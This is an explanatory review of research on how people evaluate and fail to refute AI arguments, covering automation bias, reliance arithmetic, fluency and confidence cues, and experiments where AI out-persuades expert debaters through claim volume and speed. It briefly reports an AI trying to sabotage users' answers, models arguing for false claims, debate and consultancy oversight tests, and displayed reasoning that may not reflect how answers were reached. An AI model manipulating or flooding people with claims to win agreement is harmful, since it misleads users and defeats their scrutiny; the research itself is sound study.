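# How people judge AI arguments under persuasion, and why they struggle to refute them in real time

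## What it means to judge an AI's argument, and what counts as being misled

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue for a conclusion as well as answer a question. In a live conversation, people usually have to decide whether to accept an argument before they have time to check much of it. Psychologists, human–computer interaction researchers and AI safety researchers study when people go along with the AI, when they argue back, and whether they accept its sound arguments more often than its unsound ones. The field takes its terms from research on persuasion and on pilots and other operators of automated equipment, and some of these terms have different meanings in different papers.

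### A mostly true argument with a wrong conclusion

In an invented case, a person has three minutes to answer an AI that argues that fire cannot have brought down the World Trade Center towers in 2001. In clear, confident paragraphs, the AI writes that jet fuel burns at up to about 1,000 degrees Celsius, that steel melts at around 1,500, and that the burning fuel therefore could not have melted the girders. All of this is true, but the AI then wrongly concludes that something other than the fire must have caused the collapse. Steel fails long before it melts, and at 650 degrees it has lost about half its strength. The figures come from a real exchange reproduced in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks that governments initiated at a summit in 2023. In that exchange, a human participant made the melting-point argument, and GPT-4, an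 OpenAI model, supplied the fact about strength.

This is a partly true argument, meaning that many of its statements are true but its conclusion is false or unsupported. Checking the stated temperatures would find no errors, because the fault is in the step from "did not melt" to "did not fail". The text omits the fact that exposes this fault, so the person has to remember it or look it up. Meanwhile, the AI can keep writing. Its claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in one conversation) and throughput (how much text it produces in a given time) both add to what the person must read and check in the same three minutes.

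The person might object that buildings can collapse without anything melting. Psychologists call this counterarguing, which means producing objections, silently or aloud, while receiving a message. Or the person might accept the conclusion because the AI seems to know metallurgy. This is deference, adopting a conclusion because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. A person can also be misled without deferring, by weighing the reasons carefully, finding no flaw in them, and accepting the false conclusion on its apparent merits.

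Whether the AI has also manipulated anyone is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people come to endorse their new beliefs as their own, and add that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Researchers also differ in how they use the word "persuasion". *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reserves it for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation. The broader usage suits experiments better because an experimenter can record that someone's view changed without first deciding whether the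 means were fair.

In judging arguments, misleading someone means getting them to accept a conclusion that is false or that the evidence does not support, whether or not this is intended. An AI can mislead a person without manipulating them, because of a gap in its training, and it can also use manipulation to push a person towards something true.

### Automation bias

Researchers studied deference to machines well before machines could produce arguments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used the phrase "automation bias" in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA paper on computer aids in aviation and similar settings. In an experiment with pilots of computerised cockpits, they tied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching and thinking vigilantly. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a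 problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which people follow the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary information.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights that contained 100 events needing a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Some had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenter told these students that the monitor could fail but the gauges never did. The monitor failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without one. On six other events it gave a wrong directive that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Yet the students with the monitor did better overall,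 responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the monitor's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

So people can show automation bias even when the aid helps them overall and they have a rather low opinion of it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines the term much as the aviation researchers did, as favouring automated recommendations over one's own judgment even when better information is available. Some authors distinguish it from complacency, a lapse in monitoring that, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), occurs when other tasks compete for an operator's attention. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably.

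The cockpit findings apply imperfectly to arguments. A cockpit monitor issues alerts without giving reasons, and Skitka's students had an infallible gauge on the same screen, which a person three minutes into an argument about steel does not. Still, failing to notice that the AI left out the loss of strength resembles an error of omission, and accepting its conclusion despite knowing about that loss resembles an error of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that assured, fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it covers did not test the idea directly.

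### Attitude shift, accuracy and ratings

Much of the confusion about AI persuasion comes from conflating different measurements. The most common measurement is attitude shift. People rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking with an AI or reading its text, and the persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between their result and a control group's. In a British study that Simon describes, more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their attitudes ended up about 10 points from the control group's on a scale of 0 to 100. Researchers can use this method on policy questions because it doesn't require a right answer.

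To measure accuracy, experimenters need questions with known answers. They let an AI advise or argue, then count how often people finish with the correct answer. From these data they can calculate overreliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and discrimination, which is how much more often a person accepts the AI's claim when it is right than when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, base their idea of appropriate reliance on the same ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They warn against inferring appropriate reliance from trust questionnaires, because people may trust a system that happens to agree with them or rely on one they distrust.

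Convincingness ratings come from asking people, or a program trained on people's choices, how strong an argument is or which of two texts is more persuasive. A rater does not have to change their mind, so an engineer could call the steel argument very well made and still reject it.

A large attitude shift does not by itself show that people ended up worse informed. In one experiment tabulated by Bengio and colleagues, 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories talked with an AI for three turns. Their belief fell by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. This shift is larger than the one in the British political study, and it moved people away from false beliefs. If the AI had argued for the conspiracy theories instead, a shift of the same size would have left people more misinformed. The same table includes a sabotage experiment in which 108 people spent half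 an hour with an AI that was trying to cause errors, and their error rate rose by 40 points. That result does show people going wrong, because the researchers counted mistakes. A political opinion may not contain a mistake to count, but researchers can still check whether the AI's factual statements were true and whether people came away believing the false ones.

Accuracy data also have a weakness, because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have held it all along. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting agreement mixes such people with those who relied on the AI. Researchers usually address this by collecting an answer both before and after the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used a procedure with more than one step. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only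 when someone starts out correct, receives wrong advice and switches. This stricter count gives firmer evidence that the AI caused the error, but it leaves out people who had no view before they asked, and there must be many of them in everyday use.

### When deference pays

The arithmetic of a question with two possible answers shows why going along with an AI is often sensible. Let p be the share of questions on which the AI is right. Let a be how often the person judging it accepts its answer when it is right, and b how often they accept it when it is wrong. The judge ends up correct either by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, which leaves only the right one. Hence:

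judge's accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose a is 0.9 and b is 0.8. This judge accepts nearly everything, and discrimination, a − b, is only 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, 200 questions turn out like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (170 questions) | 153 correct | 17 errors |
| AI wrong (30 questions) | 24 errors | 6 correct |

The judge assesses 159 of 200 answers correctly, or 79.5%. Accepting every answer unread would have given 85%, because the judge rejected 17 right answers and only 6 wrong ones.

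In this table, the judge would have scored higher by always following the AI, even though 24 of the 41 errors came from accepting bad answers. Looking only at the errors would therefore wrongly suggest that the judge relies on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in published experiments, where people working with an AI score below the AI alone and still lose most of their points by accepting its mistakes. The paper separates how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. It considers only cases where the human and the AI disagree, and compares the real person with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but always on the best occasions. It calls the gap between their scores discrimination loss. Reliance loss is what even the ideal chooser loses by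 following the AI too often or too seldom. Both are measured in points, so siding with the wrong party adds little to the loss when the human and the AI were about equally likely to be right.

If the AI is right only half the time, the same judge, with the same a and b, scores 55%, compared with 50% for blind acceptance. For these values of a and b, the judge's weak scrutiny helps only when p is below 2/3. Above that, the judge would do better to defer to the AI. Blanket suspicion doesn't help either, because a judge who rejects half of all arguments, whether right or wrong, scores 50% whatever the AI's accuracy.

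Better discrimination helps at both levels of AI accuracy. If the judge still accepts 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, the score rises to 87% with the more accurate AI and to 80% with the one that is right half the time. Poor discrimination is therefore a more serious problem than deference itself, which is reasonable for someone who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones and has grounds to think that most are good.

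But those grounds have to apply to the situation at hand. A model that answers 85% of questions correctly on its own may be right far less often when someone tells it which side to defend. Researchers create that situation in a test called consultancy, where one AI argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge questions it before deciding. A related test, called debate, adds a second AI that argues for the opposite answer. If the assigned answer is wrong half the time, p is 0.5, and the model's good record elsewhere gives the judge no reason to defer.

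### How the choice of test changes the result

Which AI ranks as most persuasive depends on the test. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published automated tests and ran them on the same fifteen models. In most of the tests, another language model took the listener's place, so the results are mainly about the tests and are only limited direct evidence about people. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on a third. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, and among the five most advanced models it was zero.

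The task seemed to explain more of the disagreement between tests than the outcome measure did. Grouping the tests by whether they scored a change in stance, the text itself or the listener's actions did not explain it. Tests of rational persuasion agreed fairly well with one another (0.56), while tests of manipulation agreed neither with one another nor with the other tests. With only eight tests, however, none of these groupings remained significant after statistical correction. The manipulation tests disagreed partly because some capable models decline to manipulate. Asked to argue for false claims, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue as asked, it convinced the simulated listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

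## Theories of why refuting takes more than asserting

The argument that jet fuel could not have melted the World Trade Center's steel takes one sentence to state, but answering it takes a fact about steel and an explanation of why that fact matters. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini joked on Twitter that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Debaters had exploited this imbalance for much longer. In the 1990s the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term "Gish gallop" for the style of Duane Gish, a creationist who listed more objections to evolution in live debates than his opponents had time to answer.

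Brandolini's remark is an observation about many arguments, but plenty of falsehoods are easy to refute. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". Anyone with a calculator can show that a proposed factorisation of a large number is wrong, in far less time than it would take to find the right one. Refuting takes more work when the refuter must supply a fact that the argument left out or trace a claim to its source. The effort also depends on what the audience expects. Someone who drops an argument after finding one fatal flaw has much less to do than someone who feels bound to answer every point. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that lying could be harder than refuting a lie when a second AI is there to point out flaws.

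The imbalance doesn't explain why people who can't refute a claim often accept it instead of suspending judgment. Psychologists have several theories about why they do, and philosophers have asked when it is reasonable to accept such a claim.

### Distraction and counterarguing

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think about the arguments, and those thoughts shape their attitudes. On the peripheral route, they rely on simpler cues, such as the speaker's credentials or appearance. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the route depends on people's motivation and ability to think about the message. They may lack the ability because they know too little about the subject or are distracted.

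Petty had tested the effect of attention ten years earlier, with Gary Wells and Timothy Brock. Researchers already knew that distracting listeners sometimes made a message more persuasive, and they had two explanations. Distraction might stop people from arguing back, or people might value a message more to justify the extra effort of listening to it. Petty, Wells and Brock played students recorded messages about tuition fees, some with strong arguments and some with weak ones, while the students noted where on a screen an X flashed up. Faster flashes left less attention for the message. Distraction raised agreement with the weak messages but lowered agreement with the strong ones, when it should have raised both if effort were the explanation. When the students listed their thoughts, those who had been more distracted listed fewer objections to the weak messages and fewer favourable thoughts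 about the strong ones.

So distraction made the students worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, not more gullible in general. An AI that replies at length within seconds could have a similar effect on someone still working out an objection to its previous message, although a reader, unlike the students, can stop and reread.

One problem in applying this result to AI arguments is that a "strong" argument doesn't have to be sound. Researchers in this tradition pretest arguments and count one as strong if people who attend to it respond mostly with favourable thoughts. People who know no metallurgy would probably respond well to the steel argument, and the model implies that they would agree with it more if they gave it their full attention. Blocked counterarguing can explain why people under pressure miss flaws they could have found, but not why they miss flaws they would have missed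 even without pressure.

The elaboration likelihood model and its main rival, the heuristic-systematic model, both divide persuasion into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject this division and propose a single process in which people treat both credentials and arguments as evidence, and either can be easy or hard to take in. On this view, a person in a hurry will go by whatever they can take in fastest, which could be the word "expert" or a short, bad argument.

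### Ease and confidence as cues

People need hardly any attention to judge a statement by its processing fluency, which is how easily they take it in. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The seductions of clarity*, reviews research in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or in a more legible font. Psychologists call the effect of repetition the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 study by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino that reported the effect, students rated plausible statements in three sessions two weeks apart and came to believe the repeated ones more, whether they were true or false.

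Relying on ease is often reasonable. Suppose that a fraction t of true statements feel easy to take in, and a fraction f of false ones. By Bayes's rule, someone who notices that a statement feels easy should revise the odds that it is true:

odds afterwards = odds before × t/f

If 60% of true statements and 30% of false ones feel easy to process, a statement that started at even odds and feels easy is twice as likely to be true as false. If the two percentages are equal, the feeling carries no information about whether the statement is true. As Nguyen reports, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded from a Bayesian analysis that this feeling of ease, called fluency, is a good guide when people encounter more true statements than false ones, and a better guide the larger that majority is. They also found that people can learn to rely on fluency less when it misleads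 them, but to do so people have to discover their mistakes. Builders with a bad theory of bridges find out when the bridges fall down, whereas someone with a bad theory of morality or social change may never get such a clear result.

If ease drives belief, clearer wording should make people accept more of an AI's answers, wrong ones as well as right ones. Nguyen doubts that ease alone would lead anyone to stop investigating a really important question. The classic experiments tested isolated statements with little at stake, and an argument gives people much more to think about.

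A speaker's confidence is another cue that takes little effort to use. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) link its influence to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational norm that people should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Listeners who assume a speaker is following this norm will take confidence as a sign of good evidence. The paper cites research in which people relied on witnesses' confidence even when the testimony contained contradictions or fallacies. Lack and colleagues think AI text may be compelling for the same reason, but they have not tested this.

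Much as with fluency, removing the hedges from a text should make people more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. But a human speaker who sounds confident loses credibility if the claim turns out to be wrong. Confidence should therefore persuade listeners less as they learn that a speaker is often confidently wrong, though someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never discover its errors.

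### Epistemic vigilance

If ease and confidence were enough to win belief, liars would easily succeed. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, which a false message may do better than a true one. People still communicate all the time, so they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to benefit, on average, from listening. Sperber and colleagues conclude that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which evolved together with the ability to communicate. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to a critic, Sperber (2013) argues that this vigilance is also much of the reason speakers are honest.

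The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people first believe whatever they are told and only then examine it. In one of his experiments, participants read invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Gilbert distracted them during some of the signals, and they later tended to remember a false statement as true if they were distracted during its signal. If belief works this way, people who are interrupted while evaluating an AI's claim will go on believing it.

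Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to spend effort on the correction, because nothing follows from learning that a Monishna isn't a star. In 2005, Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people assess whether to trust a message while they work out what it means. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another not to collide but still pay some attention to everyone's path, and more when someone behaves oddly.

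Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that people are not strongly gullible. They check messages against what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and evaluate arguments critically. On this account, people accept more good arguments than bad ones, and a bad argument succeeds mainly by passing the checks the listener can make. The steel argument would pass several of them, because its temperatures are right and it fits the everyday experience that metal objects stay solid in a fire.

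People who are vigilant in this way can still make many errors. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's later book *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but finds the book's further claim that vigilance makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful much less persuasive. The evolutionary argument shows only that listening to other people has been beneficial on average, which doesn't guarantee that the same mechanisms work well on a new kind of speaker. Sperber and colleagues also say that the main danger in human communication lies in other people's interests and honesty rather than their competence. Someone watching for hidden motives may therefore miss a mistake by a chatbot that has no stake in the answer.

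### Judging without the expertise to judge

Some listeners are alert and have time but still don't know enough to assess the reasons. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how such a novice could justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. Much of what the experts say will be "esoteric", meaning the novice can't know whether it is true. The novice will also struggle to tell how well the evidence supports the conclusion. This usually rules out what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires justified belief both in the premises and in their support for the conclusion. The novice can still have indirect justification, by inferring from how someone argues that they probably know more. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, the novice has some reason to side with the first. Goldman considers quick and smooth replies a far weaker sign, because practised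 debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

Novices can also look outside the argument, at whether other experts agree, what credentials the speakers have, and whether either speaker has a motive to slant the answer. Motives can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research reports on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

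Agreement is harder to use than it looks. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y agrees. On Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

A disciple who believes whatever a guru believes is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the disciple's agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. The same reasoning applies when someone checks one chatbot's answer by asking another. If the two models learned from much the same text, they may make the same mistake.

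Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, few people could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to tell. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the novice doesn't. Jurors cannot research a witness's track record during a trial, though, and a person with three minutes to answer an AI has little time to check one either. A more general objection is that it takes some expertise to know which credentials, motives or past successes are relevant.

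In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing as Scott (2013), defends a blunter policy of trusting the mainstream view in fields where one can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The essay opens with a friend in business who can't find employees with the basic skill of accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unwelcome. Alexander thinks people without this skill may be protecting themselves. He read unorthodox histories of the ancient world and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing, then the replies to the rebuttals. Since he could not judge these arguments, he decided to stop being moved by them.

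The odds formula shows when ignoring a convincing argument makes sense. Let t now be the share of arguments for true conclusions that a person finds convincing, and f the share of arguments for false ones. For a reader who finds nearly everything convincing, t/f is close to 1, so a convincing argument should barely change that reader's mind. Such a reader can consistently say "I can't answer that, and I still don't believe it". However, this policy shuts out sound arguments along with unsound ones and leaves people with whatever they believed before. It works well for ancient history, where people can fall back on an expert consensus, and less well for someone whose starting belief is a conspiracy theory.

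Nguyen is concerned with cases in which people can't judge an argument but feel that they can. He hypothesises that people, who never have time to investigate everything fully, use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought enough, and confusion as a signal to keep going. Someone who can produce the feeling of clarity artificially can therefore get them to stop before they reach the flaws. Nguyen says that the feeling comes partly from scattered facts suddenly fitting together, and partly from the sense of being able to explain new things easily. Conspiracy theories offer both, since a single hidden enemy can explain almost any event.

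This gives another reason why asserting is easier than refuting. Anyone trying to describe the world accurately has to keep the complications that make an account less clear, while a manipulator can drop them. The manipulator's system also doesn't have to survive a full investigation if it feels finished early enough to prevent one. Nguyen adds that surroundings can mislead people in this way without anyone intending it, which would cover an AI that oversimplifies because its users like simple answers. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that unifies findings from several fields and still needs more empirical work. Testing it will be hard because people who really understand something also feel that it is clear and stop looking, so false clarity is difficult to distinguish from understanding.

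### Signs of competence that cost a machine nothing

Signs of competence in people are informative partly because they are hard to fake. Someone who knows nothing about metallurgy will have trouble writing three clear paragraphs about it, so three clear paragraphs are some evidence of knowledge. A language model can write them in seconds for either side of a question. Its prose may still be evidence that it has absorbed a lot of metallurgy, but it is only weak evidence that this particular conclusion is right. This moves t/f in the odds formula towards 1, though perhaps not all the way, since a model might defend false answers a little less coherently than true ones. Experiments have to measure how large that difference is.

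Goldman's sign of expertise, having a reply to every point, is weakened in the same way. A user who raises five objections and gets five prompt answers learns very little if the model would have produced plausible answers whichever side it was on, even though the replies look like superior expertise.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* that people mistake the polish of fluent AI text for accuracy. They say that a single confident answer also satisfies people's need for cognitive closure, the desire to settle a question, so they stop checking. In their view, explanations make this worse because a coherent rationale is satisfying in itself. The mechanism is close to Nguyen's, but Xu and colleagues state it with much more certainty and do not test it on anyone. Their data come from sorting 1,223 research papers by the attitudes to AI design they express, which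 can show what researchers favour but not how users think.

Visible reasoning is a more recent sign of competence. Many models generate a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before answering, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack and colleagues argue that this display encourages people to defer. Phrases such as "on reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" make the system seem able to think, and so able to do a person's thinking for them. They believe people defer when they also see the system as an authority that knows better than they do, because the ability to think isn't enough on its own. All humans can think, but most wouldn't be trusted to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues trace the impression of authority to machines' old reputation for precision and to decades of claims that AI outperforms experts.

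Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and ran no experiment, and some of the evidence they cite concerns other kinds of AI explanation. In one clinical study, for example, some participants saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts and reasoned that "the model must know something I don't". These participants deferred to the model, but the study used an earlier kind of system, so it can't show what a displayed chain of thought adds. One testable prediction of Lack and colleagues' account is that showing the steps should increase acceptance mostly among people who already think the AI is better informed than they are.

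Lack and colleagues also object that the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. This is a good reason not to treat the steps as evidence of how the model reached its answer, but it matters less to someone judging the argument, because a proof can be valid however its author came up with it. Displayed steps can even help a critic, since a reader who sees "did not melt, therefore did not fail" has a specific inference to question, which a bare conclusion would not provide. Whether readers use the steps this way is an empirical question, and Lack and colleagues say there is no evidence that such explanations lead people to reject wrong answers. They want users to stop asking models for reasons, but they accept that deferring to an AI can be legitimate when there is good evidence of what it does well, such as a clinical trial, and the user understands its limits.

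### Predictions that experiments can separate

In an ordinary chat, an AI can be fluent, confident, prolific and fast at once, so several of these theories could explain the same mistake. An experimenter can separate them by changing one of these traits at a time and recording how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

| What might drive acceptance | What to change | Expected result |
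|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Easier wording, same claims | a and b both rise |
| Confidence | Fewer hedges, same claims | a and b both rise, less so once people have caught confident mistakes |
| Volume of claims | Higher claim density, with time to match | b rises, even if people can refute each claim separately |
| Source | A more trusted label on the same text | a and b both rise, most among people who can't judge the content |
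| Lack of time | Less time with the same text | b rises and a falls |

The last row follows from the distraction experiments if right answers come with stronger arguments. Gilbert's theory, that people believe first and evaluate afterwards, predicts instead that cutting their time would raise both a and b, because they would have less chance to reject anything. Mercier's account predicts that a will stay well above b whenever people know enough to check the content, even if the AI is fluent and sounds confident.

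Some of these changes are hard to make separately. Hedges make a sentence longer and clumsier, so removing them makes it read more smoothly as well as sound more confident. A reply with twice as many claims takes longer to read, and if everyone gets three minutes, its readers also have less time to think about each claim.

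## Experiments with live persuasion: how much the AI says and how fast

A chatbot can write several hundred words before a person has finished typing a sentence. To find out how much this matters, researchers have tested AI systems against human persuaders in live text conversations, and in one experiment they slowed the AI to a human pace. Most of these experiments measured changes in political attitudes, but one used a quiz with correct answers.

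### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026, revised November 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their main analyses before collecting data. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a persuader and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, so the measured persuasive effect excludes any change caused just by chatting with an AI. The persuading models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed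 them to argue with facts and evidence.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary crowd workers to the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies for everyone, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for a £1,000 prize on top of a bonus for each conversation.

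| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's lead over the debaters was 4.6 points across the three pooled experiments and 6.0 points in the first experiment alone, where the debaters competed.

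Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and reread their old conversations, marked with how far each one had moved the listener. At any point in a conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. The most persuasive human in the first two experiments was a coached debater, who moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

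In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for. Compared with the control group, people gave 17.2 pence more after talking with the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking with a canvasser.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took them about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and started to appear in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a capped AI to the second experiment, which had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Imposing the delay was easy, at around 92 seconds a reply. Length was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's limit every day. If E is the debaters'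 average length, M the model's average so far, and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next limit was:

limit = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

The target E was 51 words. A model that had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations would get a limit of 45 for the rest, to bring its overall average back to 51. The capped replies averaged 55 words.

With the cap in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The uncapped AI beat the capped one by 4.2 points. This is the best evidence so far that AI's advantage over expert humans depends on how much it says and how fast. A slow, brief AI can still be persuasive, since the capped AI matched the strongest group of humans in the study.

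The cap changed length and delay together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Short replies contain less evidence. Long waits may bore listeners or make the persuader seem unsure, and they give listeners a minute and a half to think of an objection. Separating these effects would take two more versions of the AI, one that wrote 294 words after a long wait and one that wrote 55 words immediately.

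### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the cap worked mainly by lowering claim density. Their automated fact-checker found about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation with the uncapped AI and about 12 with the capped one. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. People who talked to the capped AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, both by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points.

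These claim counts are correlational, however. A persuader who makes more claims also writes more words, takes up more of the listener's time, and may know more about the subject. The R² also describes a small number of group averages, so it doesn't explain much about why one conversation succeeded and another failed. The debaters' results also fit the account poorly. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The capped AI made about 12 claims but only tied with them. Either the debaters' individual claims were more persuasive, or something else about short, slow replies made the AI less persuasive.

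An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), changed the number of claims by giving the AI different instructions. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. For each conversation, the researchers randomly picked one of eight instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. The instruction to supply information worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Across all the conditions in the study, the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasive effect, or 75% among models that AI companies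 had fully trained themselves.

Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the instruction to use facts must have caused the extra persuasion. But it could also have changed the AI's tone, its choice of arguments or the length of its replies. If each claim added 0.30 points, the cap, which removed about 25 claims, should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but the reduction was only 4.2. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that later claims in a conversation add less than earlier ones.

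A third group found no overall benefit from the information instruction in the *Science* study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people, using two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it hurt GPT. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side of the issue by 20.4 points without the instruction and by 11.0 with it.

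Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive tactics. How prominently the AI used sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable relation to how far people's attitudes moved. Urging people to act, for instance by calling their state representative, was the tactic most closely associated with attitude change, although an AI may do this mainly with people who already agree. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and they rated how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the AI made. The result for evidence therefore doesn't refute the claim-density account, but it counts against a simple rule that any model will persuade better if it uses more facts.

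### A listener's time budget

If claim density does matter, more claims could persuade people by supplying more good reasons, by making the AI look knowledgeable, or by coming faster than listeners can check them. Only the last is a failure of scrutiny. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that so much information leaves people less chance to counterargue.

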